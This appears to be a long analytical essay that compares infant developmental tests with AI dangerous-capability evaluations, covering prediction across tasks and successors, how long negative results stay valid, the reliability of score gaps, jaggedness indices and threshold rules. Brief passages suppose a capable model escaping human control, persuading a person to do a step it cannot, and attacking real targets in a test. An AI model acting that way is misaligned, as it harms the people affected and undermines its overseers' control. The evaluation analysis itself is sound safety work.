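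The pattern has exceptions. Wong and colleagues found that neither the child's age at the early test nor the time between tests explained why results differed across their studies, although none of the early tests took place in the first year of life, when prediction is poorest. *Neurodevelopmental outcomes in adolescents born very and extremely preterm* found a correlation of 0.76 between scores at 18 months and reasoning in adolescence, more than a decade later. But with only 20 children in that sample, the true value could be between 0.48 and 0.90, by a rough calculation.

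### Why early tests predict so little

Random error is one reason. Babies get hungry, fall asleep or take against the examiner, and this noise weakens the correlation with anything measured later:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of early test × reliability of later test)

A test's reliability is the correlation between its scores and the scores from repeating it a few days later. If an infant test has a reliability of 0.5 and an IQ test 0.9, a true correlation of 0.54 between them will appear as 0.36. McCall and Carriger called their average correlation substantial, given how unreliable the infant measures were.

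Early and late tests also measure different things. A six-month-old is tested on reaching, looking and babbling, while a six-year-old is tested on defining words and solving puzzles. By 24 to 36 months the Bayley includes a good deal of language, and in both Vellore and Pakistan its language scores were among the best predictors of IQ. Similarly, in the twin study, genetic scores linked to adult ability predicted children's test results from the age of one or two, but not in infancy.

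Children also change between tests. In Pakistan, Bayley scores predicted IQ at age four less well for stunted children and those in poorer families, whereas McCall and Carriger found somewhat better prediction in at-risk groups. These results may be compatible, because a severe brain injury at birth has done much of its damage before the first test, while hunger and bad schooling keep affecting a child for years afterwards.

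Treatment can also make a good forecast look bad. If a low score at two leads to therapy, and the therapy works, the child will score well at six, which lowers the correlation between early and later scores. A test that people act on can therefore be more useful than its predictive validity suggests.

### From one AI test to other tasks

An AI developer may use a test to predict how well the tested model will perform on other tasks, how well the next model will perform, or how much harm people will cause with either model. These forecasts are easy to confuse, but evidence for one is only weak evidence for the others.

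Average scores are poor predictors of success on a particular task. A 14-billion-parameter AI model from DeepSeek scored 90.5% on one set of mathematics problems and 13.3% on another, although their creators described both as tests of mathematical reasoning. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues tried to make such differences predictable in *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (*Nature*, 2026).

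Researchers wrote 18 scales to rate what a question demands, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of the natural sciences. Each scale runs from 0 to 5 or more. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated 16,108 questions from 20 published tests on every scale, and its ratings agreed well with human judges' ratings. The researchers then ran 15 models on the questions and, for each model, trained a simple statistical program to predict from a question's ratings whether the model would answer it correctly.

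The predictions were scored with a measure called AUROC. It is the probability that the program gave a higher chance of success to a randomly chosen question the model got right than to a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1.

| Questions the program had to predict | AUROC, averaged over the 15 models |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
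| Tasks left out of its training | 0.81 |
| Whole tests left out of its training | 0.75 |
| Any questions, using only the model's average score | 0.50 |

On an unfamiliar test, the program ranks about three pairs in four correctly, using ratings that a person can read and check. Its probabilities were fairly well calibrated, with an average error of about four percentage points on unfamiliar tests. Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary by one of the organisations involved, reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. That seems to be a misreading of GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88, which measures ranking rather than accuracy and comes from familiar tasks.

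Prediction was weaker for the most capable models, which matter most when setting a threshold. An earlier version of the paper, posted under the same title (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025), gives results for each model. On unfamiliar tests, the prediction score for GPT-4o fell only from 0.88 to 0.83, but the score for OpenAI's o1, the most accurate of the 15 models, fell from 0.85 to 0.71. The researchers partly attribute this to a shortage of very hard questions, since the best models often succeeded even at the top of the scales.

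In principle, a developer could use this method to rate each step of a dangerous task and predict which steps a model would fail, without anyone attempting them. The tests so far used written questions, many of them exam or mathematics problems, and 15 models that are now old. Nobody knows whether the AUROC of 0.75 would hold for a cyberattack that takes a model several days.

### From one model to its successor

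Predicting the next model from the current one is riskier. In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) gave AI agents real projects that freelancers had done for pay, and counted how often the agents' work was at least as good as the freelancers'. In October 2025, the best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects.

Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports that the model reached 41.3% in November 2026. A company reassured by the first score would have been right about every agent tested at the time but would have underestimated the best agent 13 months later.

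The increase was also uneven. No earlier model in Anthropic's comparison had scored above 21.3%, so more than half of the 13-month gain came with a single release. All those earlier models would have fallen short of a 25% threshold, and the next would have passed it by 16 points. Some of the gain may come from better tools and longer running times, but a developer worried about danger has to count those too.

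The table shows that gains from the Fable 5.1 generation to the 5.2 generation varied widely between tests. Percentage-point gains are hard to compare between a test that models usually pass and one they usually fail, so the last column compares the odds of success (successes divided by failures).

| Test | 5.1 | 5.2 | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated robotics | 27.6% | 64.9% | 4.9 |
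| Freelance projects (Remote Labor Index) | 17.9% | 41.3% | 3.2 |
| Cyberattack scenarios (Mythos versions) | 61.7% | 76.3% | 2.0 |
| Protein design (Mythos versions) | 79.1% | 85.1% | 1.5 |
| Hard academic questions, with tools | 65.6% | 74.2% | 1.5 |

A developer that tracked only the academic questions would have seen a modest improvement and missed the large gain in practical work. Tracking only practical work could lead to the opposite mistake. None of these tests marks a capability threshold, but their results suggest that the best guide to a successor's dangerous ability is a series of past scores on that ability, not a general impression of how much better the new model is.

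### From test scores to harm

AI researchers have nothing like the infant studies to link test scores to real harm, because there is no set of models whose later misuse they could compare with early scores.

The closest substitutes for data on actual harm are studies of people attempting harmless versions of a dangerous task. The 2025 laboratory trial with novices showed how much the results of such studies can differ from those of written tests. Even that trial did not measure harm, because a person who can grow a virus in a supervised laboratory may not want to hurt anyone, and one who does will still have to obtain materials and avoid arrest.

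Safeguards can make it harder to tell whether a capability test was accurate, just as therapy can make it harder to tell whether a child's early score was. A model capable of assisting attacks may be linked to few of them because its safeguards worked, so anyone who judges the tests by the number of attacks needs to know which models had safeguards and how well they worked.

### Ranks and levels

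The infant studies report correlations, which measure whether children keep their places relative to one another, not how far the whole group has moved. In Vellore, the average cognitive score fell by about 16 points between 6 and 36 months, and this had no effect on the correlations. These studies therefore don't show that early results are useless for forecasting AI.

It is easy to predict how far children as a group will progress. A healthy one-year-old who says two words will almost certainly be speaking in sentences at four. The infant researchers were trying to predict whether such a child would then speak better than others her age, which is much harder.

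Capability thresholds depend on the level that models reach. A developer needs to know when some model will be able to plan a serious attack, and which company's model gets there first matters little. Levels can follow a steady trend even when the companies' ranking keeps changing, as with METR's time horizons, which have been doubling about every 3.6 months. In this respect, AI forecasters have an advantage over psychologists trying to predict a six-month-old's later ability.

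The upward trend in AI scores makes a low score less reassuring. A child with a low score may well stay near the bottom of the class, whereas a low score for the best AI model usually means that models have not developed the ability yet. Doctors know the ages at which children's growth slows as they approach adulthood, but nobody knows where AI progress will slow, or whether it will slow before models reach a given dangerous level.

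### How long a negative result lasts

Paediatricians screen the same child several times because they treat a normal result as temporary. *From toddler to school age* followed a small group of children with serious heart defects. At two, none of the 29 tested had a cognitive score well below average, but at eight three of them did, or 14% of those tested at that age. The early results may still have been accurate, because school-age tests make demands that two-year-olds don't face.

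For an AI ability that grows at a steady rate, a developer can estimate how long a negative result will last:

shelf life = doubling time × log₂(dangerous level / (measured level × gain from better elicitation)) − time needed to build safeguards

In the earlier example, a model becomes dangerous once it can complete cyberattacks that would take an expert 40 hours, and better tools could double the task length testers have measured. Suppose the safeguards take three months to build.

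| Longest attack the model completed in testing | Shelf life if ability doubles every 3.6 months | Shelf life if it doubles every 2.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 expert hours | 7.8 months | 4.5 months |
| 5 expert hours | 4.2 months | 2 months |
| 10 expert hours | 18 days | None |

A single expiry period for all negative results, such as the six months Anthropic's 2024 policy allowed, would be too short for the first row at the slower rate and far too long for the last. Building the safeguards in advance removes the final term of the formula. At the slower rate, the 10-hour result would then stay valid for 3.6 months instead of 18 days.

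The formula needs a scale on which progress is fairly regular, and the Remote Labor Index shows what can happen when progress is irregular. On a test with irregular progress, a developer should assume that a negative result no longer holds once a stronger model exists, even if only the developer's own staff can use that model. The result holds longer for the model that was tested, but new tools or further training can invalidate it at any time.

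A positive result is more likely to remain true for an AI model than for a child. Many children who score very low at two are doing fine at ten, so a doctor should test them again before drawing a lasting conclusion. An AI model that has carried out a dangerous task under proper test conditions will still be able to do it next year, and its successors probably will too. A developer can therefore accept a positive result without retesting, but it should publish every negative result with the date by which it will test again.

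## Reading an uneven profile of skills

A two-year-old can be quick with puzzles and hardly speak. If she scores 110 for puzzles and 75 for language, on scales where the average is 100, a single score that combines the two is about 92. Few clinicians would worry about a 92, but only about 5% of children score below 75 for language.

*Which Bayley-III cut-off values should be used in different developmental levels?* explains that the second edition of the Bayley scales combined language and nonverbal thinking in one mental index, and that the third edition, released in 2006, gave them separate scales. The combined index could make a child with a language problem look slow at everything. *Neurodevelopmental outcome of extremely low birth weight infants at 24 months* found that very small premature babies scored higher on the third edition than on the second, although the rate of impairment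 on another test, the Griffiths scales, had not changed. The researchers suspected that language problems had lowered the older scores.

Separate scores let an examiner see which skill is weak. But many gaps between scores are noise, and examiners can easily read too much into them.

### How reliable a gap is

When an examiner subtracts one score from another, the errors in both tests carry over into the difference, while much of what the two skills have in common cancels out. The difference is therefore usually less reliable than either score. For two equally variable scores, its reliability is

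*r*_D = ((*r*_xx + *r*_yy)/2 − *r*_xy) / (1 − *r*_xy)

Here *r*_xx and *r*_yy are the reliabilities of the two tests, and *r*_xy is the correlation between their scores. If both tests have a reliability of 0.9 and their scores correlate at 0.8, the reliability of the difference between the scores is (0.9 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8), or 0.5. Half of the variance in the difference is then error, compared with a tenth of the variance in each score.

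On a scale with a standard deviation of 15, the measurement error in the gap between a child's scores on the two skills has a standard deviation of 6.7 points. A child who is equally good at both would show a measured gap of more than 13 points about one time in 20. If children on average have no gap, a child with a measured gap of 12 points has an expected true gap of 6.

The Bayley's reliabilities are close to those in the example. *Advancing the Selection of Neurodevelopmental Measures in Epidemiological Studies* lists values of 0.91 to 0.93 for the Bayley's cognitive, language and motor scores from comparing two halves of the same test, and 0.81 to 0.87 from comparing children's scores when they take the test twice.

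The Stroop task, in which people name the ink colour of a word that may spell a different colour, is a much worse case. Researchers subtract the time people take on easy items from the time they take on hard ones. *The Relationship between Stroop and Stop-Signal Measures of Inhibition in Adolescents* reports reliabilities of 0.91 to 0.93 for the times but only 0.02 to 0.25 for the differences between them. By the formula, the times must have correlated at about 0.9, so the differences were mostly error.

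Differences between scores are not always this unreliable. *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research* applies an equivalent formula to changes in a score over time, and notes that a difference can be reliable if both tests are accurate and the true differences vary widely. If the two tests in the example correlated at only 0.4, the reliability of the gap would be 0.83. A gap between two loosely related skills therefore deserves more trust than a gap between two similar ones.

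### Profiles as diagnoses

American schools have tried to diagnose learning disabilities from gaps between a pupil's scores. In the most common version of this method, a pupil qualifies if she has a low score in a school subject, a low score in a related mental ability, and average or better scores in her other abilities. *A Misuse of IQ Scores* (Beaujean, Benson and colleagues, 2018) reviewed the evidence and concluded that the method does not identify learning disabilities accurately.

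One reason is that weaknesses are common. In a national sample of more than 7,000 people, 42% had the kind of cognitive weakness that the method requires, whereas only about 10% of Americans have a learning disability. The method's other criteria reduce the number of diagnoses but don't make them dependable. In a simulation where researchers knew which cases truly had the pattern, about half of the cases the method identified were false positives.

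A figure near 42% is roughly what ordinary variation would produce. If scores on the method's seven broad abilities correlate at 0.5 and follow bell curves, about 48% of people will score more than one standard deviation below average on at least one ability.

*Understanding Cognitive Heterogeneity in Children Referred to Mental Health Services* (Özkan and Ayaz, 2026) looked for distinct types of profile among 1,261 children at a Turkish psychiatric clinic. Each child had taken ten subtests of an IQ test. A single general factor, the weighted sum of scores that best separates the children, accounted for 50.4% of the variance. A contrast between verbal and practical skills accounted for another 11.0%. After the researchers removed each child's overall level from the scores, they found no clearly separate types, because the children differed by degrees in how verbal or practical they were.

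That study may have left out the children most examiners would call uneven, because the researchers excluded 478 children who had a zero on at least one subtest. A zero could mean that the child could not do the subtest or that nobody had given it. Özkan and Ayaz also point out that studies using a wider range of tests have found useful groupings.

Some unevenness is real. *ADHD, Subtypes and Cognitive Performance* reports that children with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder tend to score lower on working memory and processing speed than on verbal, spatial and reasoning tests. These are group averages, which cancel out much of the error in individual scores. A child may have the disorder without showing this pattern, or show the pattern without having the disorder. A clinician who sees a large gap should test the weaker skill again and ask how the child manages at home and at school.

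### Retesting a model

AI developers can reduce this kind of error much more easily, because they can retest fresh copies of a model as often as their budget allows. In the earlier example, averaging six runs of each test (the number METR uses) would raise the reliability of the gap from 0.5 to 0.86, if the errors were independent from run to run.

Repeating a test does not correct for badly chosen questions. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) describes AI errors as "local" and "opaque", because a small change in phrasing, formatting or prompt length can turn a success into a failure. If a test contains one awkwardly worded question about viruses, a model may fail it in all six runs, and the developer will have precisely measured how the model handles that wording rather than what it knows about viruses. It is better to use some of the runs for new versions of the questions.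 Repetition also does not correct errors in elicitation, such as giving the model poor tools, because every run repeats the same error.

Repeating the test also can't put two skills on the same scale. A model that passes 80% of maths problems and 60% of visual puzzles may not be better at maths than at visual puzzles, because the puzzles may be harder. A developer needs a common standard of difficulty to call a profile uneven.

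### The jaggedness index

People began calling AI "jagged" after a 2023 field experiment with management consultants, in which AI improved their work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. In *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*, Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) propose a way to measure this jaggedness, using human performance as the common standard.

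They first convert the model's score on each task into a *z*-score:

*z* = (model's score − human average) / human standard deviation

If *z* is more than 3 above or below zero, they set it to 3 or −3, so that one extreme result cannot dominate. The jaggedness index *J* is then the standard deviation of the model's *z*-scores across all *N* tasks, where *m* is their average:

*J* = √(((*z*₁ − *m*)² + … + (*z*_N − *m*)²) / *N*)

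The worked example has two tasks, a mathematics competition and a set of visual puzzles. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on the competition, against a human average of 6.24 and a standard deviation of 3.5, so its *z*-score was 1.99. It solved 41% of the puzzles, against a human average of 64.2% and a standard deviation of 22.8 points, for a *z*-score of −1.02. With only two tasks, the index is half the distance between the *z*-scores, or 1.50.

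| Model | Mathematics | Visual puzzles | Average | Jaggedness index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |
| A model with perfect scores (calculated) | 2.50 | 1.57 | 2.04 | 0.47 |

Gemini 3 Pro has a smoother profile than Gemini 2.5 Pro because it improved most where its predecessor was weakest. It is also better at mathematics, so its highest score rose while the index fell. Treating a falling index as a sign of safety would therefore be a mistake, since the newer model was more capable in both respects. Morris and colleagues warn that a "rising, smoother floor" may mean a model is gaining the all-round ability to carry out complex plans.

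The last row of the table shows another problem. The competition has only 15 questions, so no model can score above 2.50 on it, and Gemini 3 Pro had almost reached that limit. From then on, any improvement on the puzzles would lower the index, even if the model's mathematical ability were growing faster than its visual ability. The cap of 3 has a similar effect. A model that is 3 standard deviations above people at everything has an index of zero, and so does one that is 3 above at most things and 8 above at finding software flaws, even though a capability threshold should catch that kind of peak.

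The index also depends on how finely the tester divides the skills. If Gemini 2.5 Pro had taken three mathematics tests, scoring 1.99 on each, and one visual test, its index would have been 1.30 instead of 1.50. Morris and colleagues discuss three possible lists of tasks, based on human mental abilities, practical skills, or what people use AI for, and each could give a different result. The full profile also depends on how the skills are divided, but it shows readers which skills it includes.

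### One general factor or many abilities

If a single underlying ability drove most AI test results, developers could worry less about skill profiles, because they could treat a rise in the general score as a warning that dangerous abilities were rising too.

There is decent evidence for such a factor. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analyses models' scores on many tests and finds that one component accounts for about half the variance. Every test counts positively towards it. A second, much smaller component separates models that are good at using computers and completing long tasks but worse at vision and advanced mathematics from the rest. Anthropic's Claude models dominated that end of the scale, hence the title.

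Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, found an even stronger general factor. Across 19 models and five tests, it accounted for 90% of the variance, compared with the 40–60% typical of human intelligence tests. His tests covered general knowledge, mathematics, science and programming, while Epoch AI's collection also included video and computer use. Krakauer's tests were more alike, which probably explains part of the difference between his 90% and the half found in Epoch AI's data.

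Improvement over time also inflates the general factor. If a researcher tested children aged two to ten together, vocabulary would correlate strongly with jumping, because older children are better at both. The models in Krakauer's study span several years, and newer ones are better at nearly everything. When he removed the average improvement over time, much as test publishers adjust children's scores for age, the general factor still accounted for 77%.

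The factor may be weakening. On four tests, it accounted for 92% of the variance among models released between March 2023 and March 2024, but only 64% among those released after September 2024, when companies began to sell models trained to reason at length. The second group contained four models, so the decline could easily be due to chance, and Krakauer treats it as provisional.

Epoch AI distinguishes two explanations for a general factor. In the "deep" explanation, one ability underlies success on many tasks, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In the "contingent" explanation, the abilities are separate but rise together because companies pay to improve all of them. Both explanations predict similar test scores. Epoch AI considers the second component slight evidence for the contingent explanation, since Anthropic's work on programming did not also make its models exceptional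 at mathematics.

The two explanations have different consequences for a developer setting thresholds. If the deep explanation is right, a dangerous ability will rarely develop far ahead of a model's general score. If the contingent explanation is right, a company could create a dangerous ability by training a model for it, or for something close to it, while barely changing the model's general score.

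The team from Microsoft and elsewhere that built the 18 ability scales thinks factor analysis is the wrong tool for AI. It finds abilities on which test-takers differ, so it cannot detect one that every model has or that every model lacks. This is a serious objection for thresholds, because developers most want to catch abilities that no model has shown before, and factor analysis cannot detect these until some models already have them.

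Models can have only one to three underlying abilities and still be jagged, although the same team also argues that these claims are inconsistent. A general factor describes how models differ from one another, so it can be strong even when each model is very jagged, meaning that its skills are uneven by human standards. For example, three models might score 60, 70 and 80 in mathematics and 20, 30 and 40 in vision, respectively. One factor explains all the differences between the models, because a model that is better at mathematics is also better at vision by the same margin. Yet each model is far better at mathematics than at vision.

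Profile approaches, including the 18 scales, choose the abilities in advance, which avoids factor analysis. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes ten broad abilities from the leading theory of human intelligence and defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as an AI that matches a well-educated adult across all ten. GPT-5 scored full marks for reading and writing and for mathematics, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

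A profile's usefulness depends on its list of abilities, and a list made for people may omit things that only an AI can do. But a profile has the practical advantage that a developer can put "helps to acquire a pathogen" on the list before any model can do it. The general score is still accurate enough to help decide when to run the expensive tests, but too rough to replace them. Even if it accounted for 77% of the variance in some dangerous ability, the typical error in predicting that ability would be 48% as large as the spread among models, since √(1 − 0.77) is 0.48.

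### Three ways to combine scores

A developer still has to turn a profile of scores into a decision. It can average the scores, act only if every score passes some level, or act if any one does.

US states face the same choice when they decide which children under three qualify for early intervention. New York's law defines developmental delay as a delay in "one or more" of five areas: cognitive, physical, communication, social or emotional, and adaptive, meaning everyday skills such as feeding (New York State Senate's *Section 2541 Definitions*). ECTA Center's *State and Jurisdictional Eligibility Definitions for Infants and Toddlers with Disabilities* gives the detailed rule. On standardised tests, a child qualifies by scoring at least 2 standard deviations below average in one area, or at least 1.5 below in each of two. A child whose only delay is in communication generally needs to score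 at least 2 standard deviations below average.

The choice of rule has a large effect. The table shows the results of applying several rules to children whose scores in five areas follow bell curves and correlate at 0.5.

| Rule | Share of children who qualify |
|---|---|
| All five scores at least 2 standard deviations below average | 0.03% |
| Average of the five scores at least 2 standard deviations below | 0.5% |
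| Any one score at least 2 standard deviations below | 8% |
| New York's rule: one score 2 below, or two scores 1.5 below | 11% |

New York's rule suits its purpose better than an average, which would exclude most children with one severe problem, or a requirement of delays in every area, which would exclude nearly everyone. A child who can't talk needs help however well she walks. The rule also allows for some error in the scores. A single score has to be very low to count by itself, but two moderately low scores can count together because it is less likely that both are wrong.

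Other states, including New Jersey (New Jersey Administrative Code, 2024), have adopted the same structure, but there is no national standard. ECTA Center's *Summary of State and Jurisdictional Eligibility Definitions for Infants and Toddlers* (2021) counts 19 states and territories that accept a score 2 standard deviations below average in one area, 10 that accept 1.5 below in one area, and two that accept any delay at all. *Part C early intervention for infants and toddlers* (Rosenberg, Robinson and colleagues, 2013) estimated that between 2% and 78% of young children would be likely to qualify, depending on the state. Actual enrolment ranged only from about 1.5% to 7%, so a generous rule does not mean that many children receive help.

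AI researchers have used different rules to measure progress towards AGI. Hendrycks and colleagues average scores for ten abilities with equal weights, which gives GPT-5 a total of 57%. A model that was perfect at everything except storing memories would score 90%, although it could not learn a new job. Morris and colleagues instead use the minimum level that a model reaches across all skills. By that standard, the model that could not store memories would have made very little progress.

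An average is a sensible summary if people use a model's skills in roughly the proportions that the test assumes. *Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) recommends that AI companies publish results for each type of task, and shows that an average misleads an organisation whose work falls mostly where the model is weakest. For example, a model that succeeds on 95% of tasks in nine categories and 50% in the tenth averages about 90%, but a firm that does 80% of its work in the tenth category would see a success rate of 59%.

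For misuse, an average score is biased in the opposite direction. A firm has to do the work its customers want, but a criminal can often pick a crime that suits the model's strengths. An average that includes poetry, geography and music therefore understates how much the model can help a hacker.

The companies' thresholds already use the "any one" rule across areas of danger. A model that reaches OpenAI's High level in biology needs safeguards even if it is harmless in cybersecurity. But within each area, an attack usually has several steps, and all must succeed. A developer could therefore be right to count an attack as possible only if every step can succeed, and still act as soon as any one attack becomes possible.

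### Whether a weak skill makes a model safe

A model with one serious weakness can still be dangerous, even if every step of a harmful project has to succeed. If a project has three independent steps, and the model succeeds at each of the first two 95% of the time and at the third 20% of the time, it completes the project in about 18% of attempts (0.95 × 0.95 × 0.2).

But a person may be able to do the third step. The table adds someone who is good at that step and poor at the other two.

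| Who does the work | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Whole project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 95% | 95% | 20% | 18% |
| Person alone | 30% | 30% | 90% | 8% |
| Model for steps 1 and 2, person for step 3 | 95% | 95% | 90% | 81% |

Neither the model nor a person with the one skill it lacks is very dangerous alone, but together they succeed four times out of five. The model's weakness therefore doesn't protect anyone from that person.

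A model's weakness does protect people from attackers who share it. In Hong and colleagues' trial, the novices' models could answer hard virology questions, but the remaining work was in the laboratory, where the novices were weak too. Even experienced people can't always fill a gap. In Anthropic's November exercise with Mythos 5.2, the teams' reports still scored low for feasibility. If the missing skill is rare and slow to learn, a weakness in the model may stop most would-be attackers for years.

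A developer therefore has to consider how else an attacker could complete the step the model can't do. If the attacker could hire someone, buy the service or use a different AI model, the developer should give the weakness little weight. Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is helpful here because it depends on whether a model can replace scarce specialists. A model that can do so removes an obstacle that money often can't, even if it is very bad at the routine work around it.

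For misuse, then, the "any one" rule is the better starting point, applied to skills that likely attackers lack. A crude version would raise too many alarms, because some score in a long profile is bound to look high. A developer could follow New York's approach and act when a model gives a very large advantage on one step that requires scarce skills, or a moderate advantage on two. The developer could then test people working with the model on a harmless version of the whole task.

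Harm that a model causes on its own is different, because no person is there to do the third step. Morris and colleagues suggest that a very jagged system may lack the breadth to carry out complex plans across several fields. It would then still depend on people, which they think arguably makes it less likely than a smoother system to escape human control. For this kind of risk, a threshold should in principle require every skill. A model that can break into computers but can't keep a plan going for more than an hour is unlikely to run a long campaign unaided.

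A weakness in a required skill has to be severe to offer much protection. A model that succeeds on 18% of attempts will probably succeed eventually if it can keep trying, unless its failures alert defenders first. A capable model might also avoid the step it is weak at, or persuade a person to do it. The list of required skills is also a guess and could be wrong, as it was when examiners expected every baby to crawl.

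Some weaknesses make a model more dangerous. Morris and colleagues describe a "Golem Problem", in which a system has superhuman skill in a narrow field but lacks the common sense to use it safely. Claude Mythos 5 fit this description in the UK government's test in July. It was skilled enough to attack real targets, but often reasoned badly about whether they were real. Better judgement would have raised the level of its weakest skills and might have prevented the attack.

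Measurement error also makes weaknesses look larger than they are. If a model is equally good at ten steps, and each score has a typical error of 5 percentage points, the lowest of the ten scores will on average be nearly 8 points too low. A developer that bases its safety case on the weakest score is therefore using the score most likely to make the model look safer than it is. The developer should retest that skill with new questions and better elicitation before relying on the apparent weakness.

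The weakest step also needs the most frequent testing afterwards. If training raised the model's success rate on the third step from 20% to 60%, the average of the three skills would rise from 70% to 83%, which might look like ordinary progress, but the model's chance of completing the project on its own would triple, from 18% to 54%.
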